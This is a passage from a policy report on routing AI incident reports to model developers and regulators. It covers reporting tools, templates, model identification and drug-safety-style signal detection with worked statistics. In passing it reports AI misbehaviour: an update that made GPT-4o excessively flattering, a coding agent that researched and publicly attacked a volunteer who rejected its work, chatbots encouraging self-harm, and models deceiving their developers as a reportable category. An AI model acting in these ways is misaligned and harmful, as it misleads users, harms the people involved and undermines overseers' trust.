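On 1 July 2026, some of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, a free tool that does part of the centre's work. Users first answer three questions, including whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could use it maliciously. The form then shows only the relevant fields. Six fields are compulsory, and users can fill in up to 30 to give more detail.

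FLARE-AI turns the answers into a machine-readable report and suggests recipients. If the user names a model, the suggestions include its developer. The user decides who gets the report and can also download it and send it themselves. FLARE-AI accepts reports of ordinary failures as well as security flaws, so a hospital could use it to report the missing "not" without describing an attack.

At its launch, the tool delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Longpre and colleagues stress that it is not a compliance tool and doesn't prepare reports for regulators such as the EU AI Office. They leave for future work the flaws that pass from one model to another through retraining or shared data. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports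 or faster repairs.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes one of FLARE-AI's connections, which can send reports to the platform of CERT/CC, an established coordinator. CERT/CC staff review the reports and, if they think it warranted, contact the affected developers and product makers. They can also assign a CVE identifier. News of a security flaw in a shared model could plausibly reach everyone concerned this way, but only if someone chooses to report the flaw and the staff know which products use the model.

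AI developers have also joined the CVE programme as finders of flaws in other companies' software. A pilot described in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws their models discover. The companies must check each finding, notify the software's maker before publishing and, where feasible, propose a fix. A product maker that finds an error in one of these companies' models has no comparable obligation to the company.

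### A fault in one answer out of 200

The Log4j flaw was easy to demonstrate because anyone who sent the right line of text to a vulnerable server got the same result, and an engineer could point to the code responsible. But suppose that after the update, the model drops "not" from one sentence in 200, the rate at the European bank described earlier. An engineer who tests 20 sentences has about a 90% chance of seeing no error, and might reasonably conclude that the customer made a mistake.

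If each sentence has the same independent chance *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of one in 200, the engineer needs about 600 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Showing that the update raised the error rate takes more tries. If the old version made the error once in 1,000 sentences, 5,000 tries with each version would produce about five errors from the old one and 25 from the new one, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. The engineer can afford thousands of tries with a hosted model, but can compare the two versions only while the developer still offers both.

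The errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. An average error rate of one in 200 could come from a few phrases that fail half the time and many that never fail. An engineer with the patient's exact words might then reproduce the error in a few tries. An engineer who knew only that "the device misunderstood a patient" might test many sentences without finding one that fails. The developer may also need the product's prompt, which the product maker may regard as a trade secret.

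Repairs are also harder to confirm. A programmer can remove the feature that made Log4j fetch code and check that it is gone. If a developer retrains the model and sees no errors in 600 tries, it can be fairly confident only that the error rate is now below one in 200. Retraining may also change answers that have nothing to do with the word "not". Going back to the old version avoids some of this risk but brings back any faults the update had corrected.

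Flaws in ordinary software can also be hard to reproduce or fix. Some bugs appear only when two events happen at nearly the same instant, and Apache needed several attempts to fix Log4j. But the developer of a hosted model can replace it for all customers at once, which Apache could not do with Log4j.

The embargo suits ordinary model errors less well than any other part of coordinated disclosure. Secrecy makes sense while attackers could use a flaw, including a trick that defeats the safeguards of several models, but it does little good when a model used in a hospital drops the word "not". The other product makers could add a workaround or return to the old version as soon as they heard about the error, so the developer should usually warn them before it has a fix. CVE rules already recommend assigning identifiers whether or not a fix is available.

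A duty to report also creates work for those who receive the reports. At the CVE forum in July 2026, speakers described open-source maintainers struggling with duplicates, false alarms and long AI-generated reports that hid the real problem. They asked for short reports with a demonstration of the flaw and, where possible, a test and a proposed fix. A model developer with thousands of customers could face the same problem if every product maker forwarded every odd answer. Reports that gave the exact input, the model's version and the number of tries and failures would let the developer start with the errors it could reproduce.

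## Identifying the model and pooling reports across deployments

The four failures in the earlier example look unrelated until somebody records that all four products were running the same model.

### What a report would have to record

Call the shared model M. A useful report about the triage device would contain six items.

| Item | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained M | Shows whom to contact |
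| Model and version | M, version of 14 September | Groups similar reports and lets an engineer repeat the test |
| Date and time | 2 October, 09:42, with the time zone | Narrows down the version if nobody recorded it |
| Request number | The number that came back with the answer | Finds the exchange in the logs |
| Product configuration | Device software 3.2, the maker's instructions and settings, any connected tools | Helps separate model faults from product faults |
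| Fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) | Yes, by the device maker in June | Shows that the model may no longer behave like the original |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends recording the exact versions of the model and the system around it, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

The request number is short and reveals nothing about the patient to an outsider, but the right company can use it to find the conversation. OpenAI already uses a conversation number this way when users send it feedback. The number is useful only while somebody keeps the logs. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, in 2025 Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both companies let approved customers opt out of storage, except where the law requires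 it. A hospital with such an agreement would have to keep its own copy of the text or rely on the device maker to keep one.

The hospital won't know most of these details, but the device's software could attach them automatically when someone presses a button to report a problem. This requires the maker to have kept the right records. Sidhu and colleagues propose logging inputs, outputs, model versions and settings, along with a dated record of every model update, round of fine-tuning and change to the safeguards.

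### Where the information could come from

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A field on the report form | The model that the reporter thinks was responsible | The reporter may not know |
| A register of products | Which products use the same model | It becomes wrong if the maker changes models and doesn't update it |
| An AI bill of materials | The product's models, versions and suppliers, in a format computers can read | It describes the product, not the answer that caused harm |
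| Logs held by the platform or developer | Which version answered a particular request | They are confidential and temporary, and don't cover copies on a customer's own computers |

Two common formats for software bills of materials can also describe AI models. CycloneDX, which the software security foundation OWASP maintains, has had a component type for machine-learning models since 2023. An entry can give the model's name, version and supplier, and the earlier model it was based on. The format also covers outside services, so a maker can list a model it rents. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added fields for AI in 2024. They cover details such as the model's type and known limitations, and can link the model to its training data.

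These files are only as precise as the maker's entries. A maker can validly describe the model a device uses as "M, latest version", but an investigator can't determine from that entry which version the device was using at 09:42 on 2 October.

Combining the sources would work better than using any one alone. The hospital could report the product and the time. A register with dates would show that the device had used M since June, and the developer's release list would show which version was running that morning. The request number could resolve any doubt. Device makers might object to publishing their suppliers' names, but a regulator could keep that part of the register confidential. The regulator should also provide a list of models to choose from, because a free-text box would soon contain several spellings of each name.

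Developers' published policies rarely mention tracing outputs back to a model. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 companies and found an explicit reference to downstream attribution in only two, Microsoft's and NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's framework describes watermarks in its models' outputs. The other nine companies may have attribution measures that they haven't published.

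### When the model's name is not enough

A developer can change a model without changing its name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. Reports from before and after that date could all correctly name GPT-4o while describing different behaviour. Developers often let customers choose between a fixed, dated version and a general name that always points to the newest one. A product maker that uses the general name needs to save the exact version returned with each answer. The version may not reflect a change to a filter that the developer runs alongside the model, so the time of the incident is worth recording too.

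Some products switch between models. The owner of the teddy bear Kumma could choose a model on a website. Other products send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or change suppliers during an outage. An investigator would need to know which model produced the reported output, and even an accurate bill of materials listing all the models would not show that.

For a model with openly published weights, a product maker can calculate a hash, a short code derived from the file. Identical files have the same hash, so two hospitals could confirm that they were running the same model even if their suppliers had given it different names. But fine-tuning the model, or compressing it to run on a smaller computer, changes the hash and may leave a fault in place. The maker therefore needs to record the original model as well as its own version. If a supplier removes that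 record and renames the model, a later incident report may be traceable only to the supplier.

Identifying the model is even harder when several agents work in a chain. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a payment system. A bank might use one model to summarise a customer's complaint and another developer's model to decide on the refund. If the summary drops a "not" from the complaint, the second model makes a reasonable decision based on a false statement. A report that named only the second model would go to the wrong developer.

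*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping the inputs and outputs of every model in a multi-agent system, and of the ordinary software that passes text between them. This is feasible when one company runs the whole system. If the agents belong to several companies, each will have only part of the record, and the companies would need to pass along a common case number to join the parts.

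### Three templates compared

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) contains 29 general criteria for incident reports, chosen from 88 candidates in four existing systems. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is the draft form for makers of high-risk products. Sidhu and colleagues wrote their own template after comparing these and other proposals.

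| Item | OECD framework | Commission's draft form | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the underlying model | Optional, in a field shared with the deployer | No field | No field, unless the developer files the report |
| Model and version | Optional, and may refer to the product | Product details only | Compulsory |
| Time of the incident | Optional date | Dates | Dates, marked as known, estimated or unknown |
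| Request number | No field | No field | No field |
| Product configuration | Some optional details, such as level of autonomy | Software and firmware versions | Optional description |
| Fine-tuning | No field | No field | No field |
| Several AI systems | Optional box and explanation | No field | Repeat the entry for each system |
| Steps to reproduce the failure | Optional | No field | No field |

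Only seven of the OECD's criteria are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. A hospital could complete all seven without naming the product or the model. But Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more criteria compulsory, so a regulator could adopt the framework and require the model's name.

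The "Model" box on the Commission's form sits among the catalogue and serial numbers and refers to the product, not the underlying AI model. The box for the "date and time of detection" has no space for the time. These gaps matter because the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists the early identification of harmful patterns as one purpose of reporting. An authority could find a pattern across two companies' devices only if both companies had mentioned M in their descriptions.

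On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a separate form for developers of the most capable models. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* explains that the form's fields follow the Code of Practice. A report should therefore name the model, but a developer can only file one if it has heard about the incident.

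Sidhu and colleagues' template would be the most useful of the three for grouping reports by model, but it has no box for marking the model as unknown, as it does for dates. A hospital that doesn't know the model might guess, or enter the name of the device. For pooling, "unknown" is better than a wrong name because an analyst can leave out reports marked that way.

Sidhu and colleagues attribute the differences between templates to disagreement about what incident reports are for. An engineer looking for the cause of a failure wants a lot of detail about it, while an analyst looking for patterns needs only a few facts, reported in the same form by everyone.

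### Missing data in a test of ten incidents

Missing information can also affect whether an authority takes an incident seriously. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and applied them to ten cases. Five cases qualified for escalation, two qualified for an alert (sharing information or offering support), and three qualified for neither.

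One criterion combines incidents that have the same underlying cause. Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image fell below the severity threshold, but this criterion combined them, and together they passed it. Reports of psychological harm from chatbots also passed the threshold only when combined.

This criterion can't work if nobody knows what the incidents have in common. In one of the ten cases, an AI coding agent researched a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project and publicly attacked him. Investigators could identify neither the agent's operator nor the underlying model. The case received an alert because of what the agent had done, but they could not search for other incidents involving the same model.

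Even when developers publish figures, those figures may be impossible to add together. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic has measured conversations with "disempowerment potential". Gomez and colleagues note that these categories overlap but don't match. They propose first agreeing on common categories, then continuously monitoring the rate of each and raising an alarm when one rises unusually fast.

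The researchers who ran the test judged the cases against their own criteria, and other people might have classified some of them differently. More data from developers would not have solved every case. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns in the sample, which the developers' logs alone would not have revealed.

### What public incident databases record

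The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mainly from news articles, has separate fields for developers and deployers. But its definition of a developer covers anyone who produced "either the parts or the whole intelligent system". A report about the triage device could therefore list the company that trained M and the company that built the device in the same field, without showing which did what.

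*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025. The developer and the deployer were the same organisation in almost 45% of them. Both were unknown in 9.4%, most of which involved deepfakes. When another business had deployed a large technology company's language model, the researchers found no official response from either company in the database.

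The database relies almost entirely on English-language media, so these percentages describe what journalists covered and volunteers submitted. Perset and colleagues' list of what the OECD's own incident monitor records includes the type of harm, the industry and the people affected, but not the developer, the deployer or the model.

Harms are also difficult to count in these databases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a search of the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The search found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 included six individual cases, three safety tests and three broader accounts, one of them based on OpenAI's figures for its users. The total for 2025 ranged from about 10,000 to about 110,000, depending on how the researchers counted the people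 in the broader accounts.

### How drug safety pools reports across brands

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Ibuprofen is the active substance in Nurofen, Advil and many supermarket painkillers. If one patient has stomach bleeding after taking Nurofen and another after taking a supermarket's own brand, their reports name different products from different companies. The EU's drug-safety database, EudraVigilance, links both products to ibuprofen. Reporters also describe the reaction with a term from MedDRA, a standard medical vocabulary, so a search for ibuprofen and stomach bleeding finds both reports.

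A company with an EU authorisation for a medicine can also search the database for reports on its active substance, including reports about competitors' brands, though access to patients' details is limited. A small manufacturer that has received three reports of bleeding can find out whether other companies have received 300. If AI incident reporting worked this way, the maker of the triage device could look up M and find the report about the bank's refused refund.

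Pooling AI reports would need equivalents of both the substance name and the medical vocabulary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that general-purpose AI can cause many kinds of harm in many settings. The hospital might report a wrong summary, the bank a disputed payment, the driver a lighting failure and the shop customer toxic fumes, and someone would have to recognise all four as a "dropped negation". Language models could do some of this sorting, as they did in the search for chatbot incidents, with people checking the results.

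Drug safety also offers a way to handle modified models. Two companies' versions of a biological medicine, which comes from living cells, may differ slightly. EU rules therefore aim for reports on these medicines to give the brand name and batch number as well as the substance. Similarly, a database could file a fine-tuned copy under M while keeping the copy's own name and version. An analyst could then examine all the copies together or check whether the problem came from only one.

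The comparison with ibuprofen is imperfect because model M may change overnight, while ibuprofen remains the same molecule. M's name also doesn't appear on the product, so it is harder to identify than the ibuprofen in a packet, which a pharmacist knows is there.

### Finding a signal in the pooled reports

Drug-safety analysts often look for unusual patterns using the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of reports about one drug that mention a given problem with the same share for all other drugs. The same calculation works for reports about AI models.

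Suppose that the four regulators pool 2,000 reports that name a model.

| | Dropped negations | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 18 | 222 | 240 |
| Other models | 33 | 1,727 | 1,760 |

Dropped negations make up 18 of the 240 reports on M (7.5%) and 33 of the 1,760 reports on other models (1.875%), so their share is four times as high for M. If M had the same percentage as the others, it would have had four or five such reports instead of 18.

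Small numbers can produce a high ratio by chance, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval. They take the natural logarithm of the ratio, then add and subtract 1.96 times the standard error:

√(1/18 − 1/240 + 1/33 − 1/1,760) ≈ 0.285

Converting back from logarithms gives an interval of about 2.3 to 7.0. The whole interval is well above 1, the value that would mean no difference between M and the other models.

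In 2001, Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed a widely used rule for drug reports in Britain. A combination of drug and reaction counts as a signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2 and chi-squared, a standard test statistic, is at least 4. M meets all three conditions.

Now suppose the regulators don't pool their reports. Each has 500 reports, 60 of them about M, and the 18 dropped negations are split 6, 5, 4 and 3 among the regulators.

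| Regulator | Dropped negations, M | Dropped negations, other models | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration | 6 of 60 | 9 of 440 | 4.9 | 1.8 to 13.3 |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 5 of 60 | 8 of 440 | 4.6 | 1.5 to 13.6 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 4 of 60 | 8 of 440 | 3.7 | 1.1 to 11.8 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 3 of 60 | 8 of 440 | 2.8 | 0.8 to 10.1 |
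| All four together | 18 of 240 | 33 of 1,760 | 4.0 | 2.3 to 7.0 |

Three of the regulators could find something suspicious on their own if their reports named the model and used a common term for the error. Without the model's name, the Food and Drug Administration would see 15 dropped negations in 500 reports and have little reason to connect any of them. Even with the name, it might find that all six of M's errors came from one triage device and reasonably suspect the device. The pooled reports point to M because the same error appears in products that have little else in common.

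If only a third of the reports name the model, the pool contains 6 dropped negations in 80 reports on M and 11 in 587 on other models. The ratio is still 4.0, but the interval widens to about 1.5 to 10.5. If the six reports on M were split evenly among four regulators, each would have one or two, too few to meet the British rule.

This calculation assumes that names are missing at random. If product makers look up the model mainly when they already suspect M, the ratio will be too high. If they leave out M's name to protect their supplier, some of the evidence against M will be missing from the reports.

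### Why a signal is not proof

The ratio, like the number of reports in the FDA's MAUDE database, doesn't show how often the failure occurs. To calculate a rate, an analyst needs usage figures, which the developer may have for a model it hosts but not for copies on other companies' computers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

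The ratio compares shares of reports, so unrelated problems can change it. If an outage led to 720 extra complaints about M, dropped negations would make up only 18 of 960 reports and the ratio would drop to 1.0, although M would be misreading as many sentences as before. If the developer instead fixed half of M's other problems, and the reports about them fell from 222 to 111, the ratio would rise to 7.4, making M look worse even though it had improved.

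Publicity can have a similar effect. After a newspaper reports that M drops the word "not", customers who had blamed themselves for a misunderstanding may file complaints, while users of other models don't. Analysts can check for this by looking separately at incidents reported to the regulator before the article appeared.

Duplicates are another common problem. A patient, a hospital and a device maker may all report the same event. If nine of M's 18 reports were duplicates, the remaining 9 of 231 would give a ratio of 2.1, with an interval from about 1.0 to 4.3, which is a much weaker signal. Request numbers would make duplicates easy to find, since two reports with the same number describe the same answer.

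The most misleading cause may be a difference in how people use the models. Suppose that only conversational products produce reports of dropped negations. M is popular for such products, and they account for 200 of its 240 reports but only 367 of the 1,760 reports on other models. Among conversational products, dropped negations make up 18 of 200 reports for M and 33 of 367 for the others, or 9% in both cases. The ratio therefore falls from 4.0 to 1.0, and M is no worse than its competitors.

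Drug-safety analysts encounter this when a suspected reaction turns out to be a symptom of the illness being treated. Evans and colleagues found 481 signals for 15 new drugs. About 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation.

Comparing two versions of M avoids much of this difficulty, because mostly the same products used both. Suppose 3 of the 120 reports on the version before the September update involve dropped negations, compared with 15 of the 120 reports on the new version. The ratio is 5.0, with a wide interval of about 1.5 to 16.8, and publicity or duplicates could still explain part of the increase. But an engineer would have good reason to compare the two versions in tests.

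## Proposed routes to model developers and AI regulators

Once an analyst finds a signal in pooled reports, someone still has to tell the developer, which can retrain the model. Most published proposals for AI incident reporting focus more on informing governments than on informing developers. Together they suggest four routes: the product maker could tell the developer, the sector regulator could forward the report, a central hub could collect copies from every regulator, or developers and AI authorities could search a shared database.

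To compare the delays, suppose the American hospital in the example notices on day 0 that the triage device's mistake has seriously injured a patient, and everyone then takes as long as the rules allow.

### The product maker tells the developer

The hospital has ten working days to inform the device maker, so the maker hears by day 14. If a law or contract required the maker to tell the model's developer within another 72 hours, the developer would know by day 17.

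The trigger for the reporting duty matters more than the deadline. If the maker's engineers had to report only causes they had identified, they would have nothing to report, because they worked around the problem without finding its cause. They would have to report the missing "not" if the duty covered any serious wrong answer that they could not trace to their own software.

Companies tend to use gaps in a loosely drafted reporting trigger to avoid disclosing incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites Kesari's research on American data breach laws. Where a state exempted encrypted data, companies did not report a breach even if the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

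The best argument for putting the duty on product makers is that people usually complain to the company they dealt with directly. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. The bank's customer will probably write to the bank and may never contact a regulator. The other three routes begin with reports to regulators, so they would miss many such complaints.

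A developer could impose the reporting duty through its standard terms, which takes little work because every customer accepts the same text. The clause would need to state what to report, how soon, to whom and with what evidence. The developer should also promise something in return, such as an answer within a fixed time and no suspension for customers that report their own failures. Other product makers have reason to want protection from suspension in writing, because FoloToy lost its access to OpenAI's models. In the EU, the clause would fit naturally in the written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and its model supplier.

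Contracts that require customers to report failures are hard to enforce, because the developer can't tell which failures went unreported. A legal duty would probably work better, because a regulator that already inspects a device maker's complaint files could check whether the maker had passed the right ones on to the developer.

Developers also need a way to receive the reports. Wei and Heim found that some model developers had no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms did not always ask what had happened. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI services to give users a way to report problems. A complaint button in a chatbot is of little use to a device maker with several hundred test results, so developers would need a separate channel for business customers, staffed by engineers.

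This route is fast and fairly cheap, but it relies on companies that may prefer to keep quiet. It also gets slower with each extra company that has to pass the report on. For example, the carmaker would have to tell the supplier of its voice assistant, which would then have to tell the developer. The shop would have nothing to pass on, because its customer blamed the cleaning fluid.

### The sector regulator forwards the report

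Two American consumer agencies already forward complaints to the company the customer named. They and other regulators could add the model's developer as a second recipient.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend building on existing reporting systems. Reports of AI failures in medical devices, for example, would still go to the FDA, and cross-references would flag cases that concern other agencies. Companies would not have to file the same facts twice, and the officials who first read each report would know the field.

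*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which a group of academics wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, lists upstream suppliers and downstream companies among the possible recipients of incident information. It suggests keeping incident reports confidential but letting agencies share anonymised findings with other developers that could benefit. It adds that a system for routing researchers' flaw reports could also carry incident reports.

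The FDA would receive the triage report by about day 44. If it forwarded the report within five working days, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission aims to do, the developer would receive it by day 51. The bank customer's complaint could arrive much sooner, because the customer sends it directly to the agency. The developer would then have letters from several regulators and could compare the cases itself.

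Each regulator would need staff to identify the model involved, remove personal details and decide which reports were worth sending, so dozens of agencies would duplicate this work. Some regulators would also need new legal powers, since confidentiality rules may prevent them from showing one company's report to another.

Regulators may also be reluctant. Wei and Heim note that an agency can have a reason not to seek out incident reports if they might reflect badly on it. An agency that had cleared the triage device might be in that position. The most serious weakness, though, is that the agency won't know where to send a report if the report doesn't name the model and the agency has no register to consult.

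### A central hub receives copies from every regulator

A hub would give the reports to one team of analysts. In *AI incident reporting* (2024), written for the non-profit Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane proposed a step towards one in Britain. The government's technology department would begin with a pilot database covering the most urgent gap, and could eventually collect all AI incident reports from British regulators. Shaffer Shane argued that individual regulators would probably miss the new kinds of harm that frontier models cause, and that ministers should not have to learn of them from the news. The hub would also help coordinate the response to major incidents and give Britain's AI Safety Institute early warnings.

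In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto (2025) asked the US Congress to set up a national hub for voluntary reports.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed a federated system in which one authority would set minimum requirements and many agencies and other organisations would adapt them to their own fields. This hybrid system would combine compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people in the field, and reports from the public and journalists. Dixon and Frase also wanted an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. They had seen voluntary reporting in American healthcare miss incidents and produce figures that could not be compared.

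A 2025 follow-up, summarised by Sidhu and colleagues, sets out the common fields for incident reports. A report would cover the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. It would also include documents describing the system and its model. Near misses would be reported as well as actual harm. The technical data matter most for upstream routing, because if four regulators used a common field for the model, a hub could sort their reports by model as soon as they arrived.

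American cybersecurity law offers a precedent for copying incident reports to a central hub. Gailmard and colleagues explain that a 2022 Act on incidents in critical infrastructure requires federal agencies that receive a report of a cyber incident to share it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The reporting company therefore doesn't have to know about the hub or decide whether its case belongs there.

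The main advantage of a hub is that analysts can spot a pattern sooner. In the previous section's example, four regulators received 18 reports of model M dropping a "not". Suppose the reports arrived evenly over six months, and that an analyst needed at least three before suspecting anything. The hub would receive one every ten days, so its third would come 20 days after its first. The FDA, with six of the reports, would wait 60 days between its first and third. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, with three, would wait 120 days.

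If regulators had to copy each report to the hub within 24 hours, the hub would have the triage case by day 45. It could forward the case to the developer immediately, or wait for two more cases and send stronger evidence around day 65, though waiting would be hard to defend if the case involved a death or serious injury.

A hub can also receive reports first and pass them on to regulators. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, is a single place to report oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and it passes each report to the right agency. This is easier for the person reporting, but somebody with a faulty triage device would have to know that the hub existed. Copying reports that regulators already receive avoids that problem.

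Who runs the hub affects what companies will report. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage both to learn from failures and to punish the people responsible, because fear of punishment deters reports. American aviation separates the two functions. NASA, which has no power over airlines, collects voluntary safety reports for the aviation regulator and removes the names. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. American railways tried the same arrangement with NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. An AI hub that relied on voluntary reports could easily have similarly low participation, which is another reason to put the duty to copy reports on regulators.

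Hubs can be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that CISA's compulsory reporting system will cost billions of dollars to run for ten years, though they think the benefits far exceed the cost. An AI hub that only received copies of incident reports would need fewer staff, because other agencies would do the first review.

The greatest risk is that the hub learns about a fault but does not tell the developer. Only some of these proposals mention sending findings back to companies, and a quarterly summary for ministers does not inform the developer. The law creating the hub would have to require it to notify the developer when the evidence reached a certain level.

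### Developers and AI authorities search a shared database

Regulators could instead be required to upload their reports to a common database, so that nobody would have to forward them. Developers could search it for reports about their own models, much as drug companies can look up reports on an active substance. Frontier AI authorities could search reports about any developer's models.

If the FDA uploaded the triage report on day 44 and the developer searched once a week, it would find the report by day 51. After discovering a fault, the developer could also search for older cases without asking four agencies for their files.

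Outside researchers could help if they had access to a version of the reports without confidential details. Gailmard and colleagues examined 11 American reporting systems, mostly for health, transport and cybersecurity, and found that all of them gave the public some access to data, even if only to summaries or anonymised reports. Researchers have used the FDA's drug database to find early signs of drug interactions. Journalists and rival developers would also search the reports, which might usefully put pressure on a developer that preferred not to look for problems itself.

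Most of the work on a shared incident database comes at the start, in agreeing on common fields, removing personal details and deciding who may see what. After that, each extra search takes almost no effort. But a developer can choose not to search the database. A law could require weekly searches, though this would work only if the reports named the models.

| Route | Who bears the duty | When the developer could hear of the triage case | Main cost | Weakest point |
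|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product maker tells developer | Product maker | Day 17 | Engineers' and lawyers' time at each company | The maker may keep quiet |
| Regulator forwards report | Each sector regulator | Day 51 | Repeated work at many agencies | The regulator may not know the model |
| Central hub | Regulators copy, the hub notifies | Day 45, or about day 65 if it waits for two more reports | A permanent staff of analysts | The hub may not tell anyone |
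| Shared database | Regulators upload | Day 51 with weekly searches | Setting up common fields and access rules | Nobody may look |

The dates for the last three routes depend mostly on the 44 days before the FDA receives its report. If the hospital sent copies of its reports on serious cases directly to the hub, they could arrive by day 14.

### What governments and companies have adopted

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper that covers the EU and 19 countries but not the United States or China, has the most thorough count of provisions on serious incident reporting. It found 27 that required or recommended some form of reporting as of 30 July 2026. Eight of the jurisdictions, including Canada and Switzerland, had none. None of the 19 countries had a binding duty in force for AI providers to report serious incidents.

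Each provision asks one organisation to report on its own model, product or service. The researchers found no rule that requires anyone to combine reports from different providers or compare them across models, and no body responsible for keeping an overview of them all. The EU's rules come closest, but they still produce a separate view of each provider.

The survey counted only measures aimed at general-purpose AI, so it leaves out ordinary device, vehicle and product law, which can be better at combining reports. The researchers note that some financial rules require firms to group their incidents to find common causes, and that none of the AI provisions requires this.

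Several countries use existing reporting channels for AI incidents. South Korea's voluntary financial guidelines ask firms to report certain AI incidents to their supervisor immediately. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report suspicions involving generative AI and deepfakes, which makes those cases easier to find later. These channels reach companies that regulators already know, but they keep their original reporting criteria, so a wrong answer from an AI model may not qualify for reporting if it causes no data breach, outage or suspicious payment.

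Britain has not built the hub that Shaffer Shane proposed. The survey found two British provisions on reporting: a non-binding template for developers and official arrangements that were not yet operating.

California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier models, about three months after its expert report. The law requires developers of these models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. New York has adopted the same definition.

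A patient's death after a misread sentence fits none of SB 53's categories of reportable incident. Even if it did, the law relies on the developer to report what it knows. Members of the public can also send reports to the state, but the law doesn't require a hospital or device maker to inform the developer.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a centre for sharing information about AI security threats. Gailmard and colleagues call the plan a positive first step but want it to cover other critical AI failures, with both compulsory and voluntary reports.

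In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, also agreed to exchange safety information with one another. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the participants. They share information about exploitable weaknesses, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities such as helping with biological weapons. The Forum reports that this has led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no examples.

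The Forum distinguishes this voluntary sharing, which runs in all directions, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event. It warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to reporting duties. That concern is fair for early findings about a new attack, but it is a poor reason to keep a known injury out of the formal channel. Hospitals and device makers are also not part of the exchange.

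### Objections and replies

Developers may need outside reports even though they can monitor the traffic to their own models. In the Microsoft study by Chen and colleagues, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services. The monitors also raised more false alarms in these services, at 11.0% compared with 3.8% in other services.

"People" included Microsoft's own engineers, and only 14.5% of the incidents that the researchers sorted by symptom involved invalid output; most were slow service or failed deployments. The 38.3% figure therefore does not estimate how many wrong answers monitors miss. However, the researchers found that users often identified the invalid answers. A developer whose model runs on somebody else's cloud may also have no traffic to monitor.

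One objection to sending reports to model developers is that most failures come from the product rather than the model. A developer can't fix a device that captures scans badly or a shop that strips words from its labels. Product makers can screen out many of these cases by running the input on the model alone before sending a report. If they still can't tell where the fault lies, it makes sense to send the report and say so, because the same error may have turned up elsewhere. The developer should be able to return a report with its test results, so that the maker at least knows where to look next.

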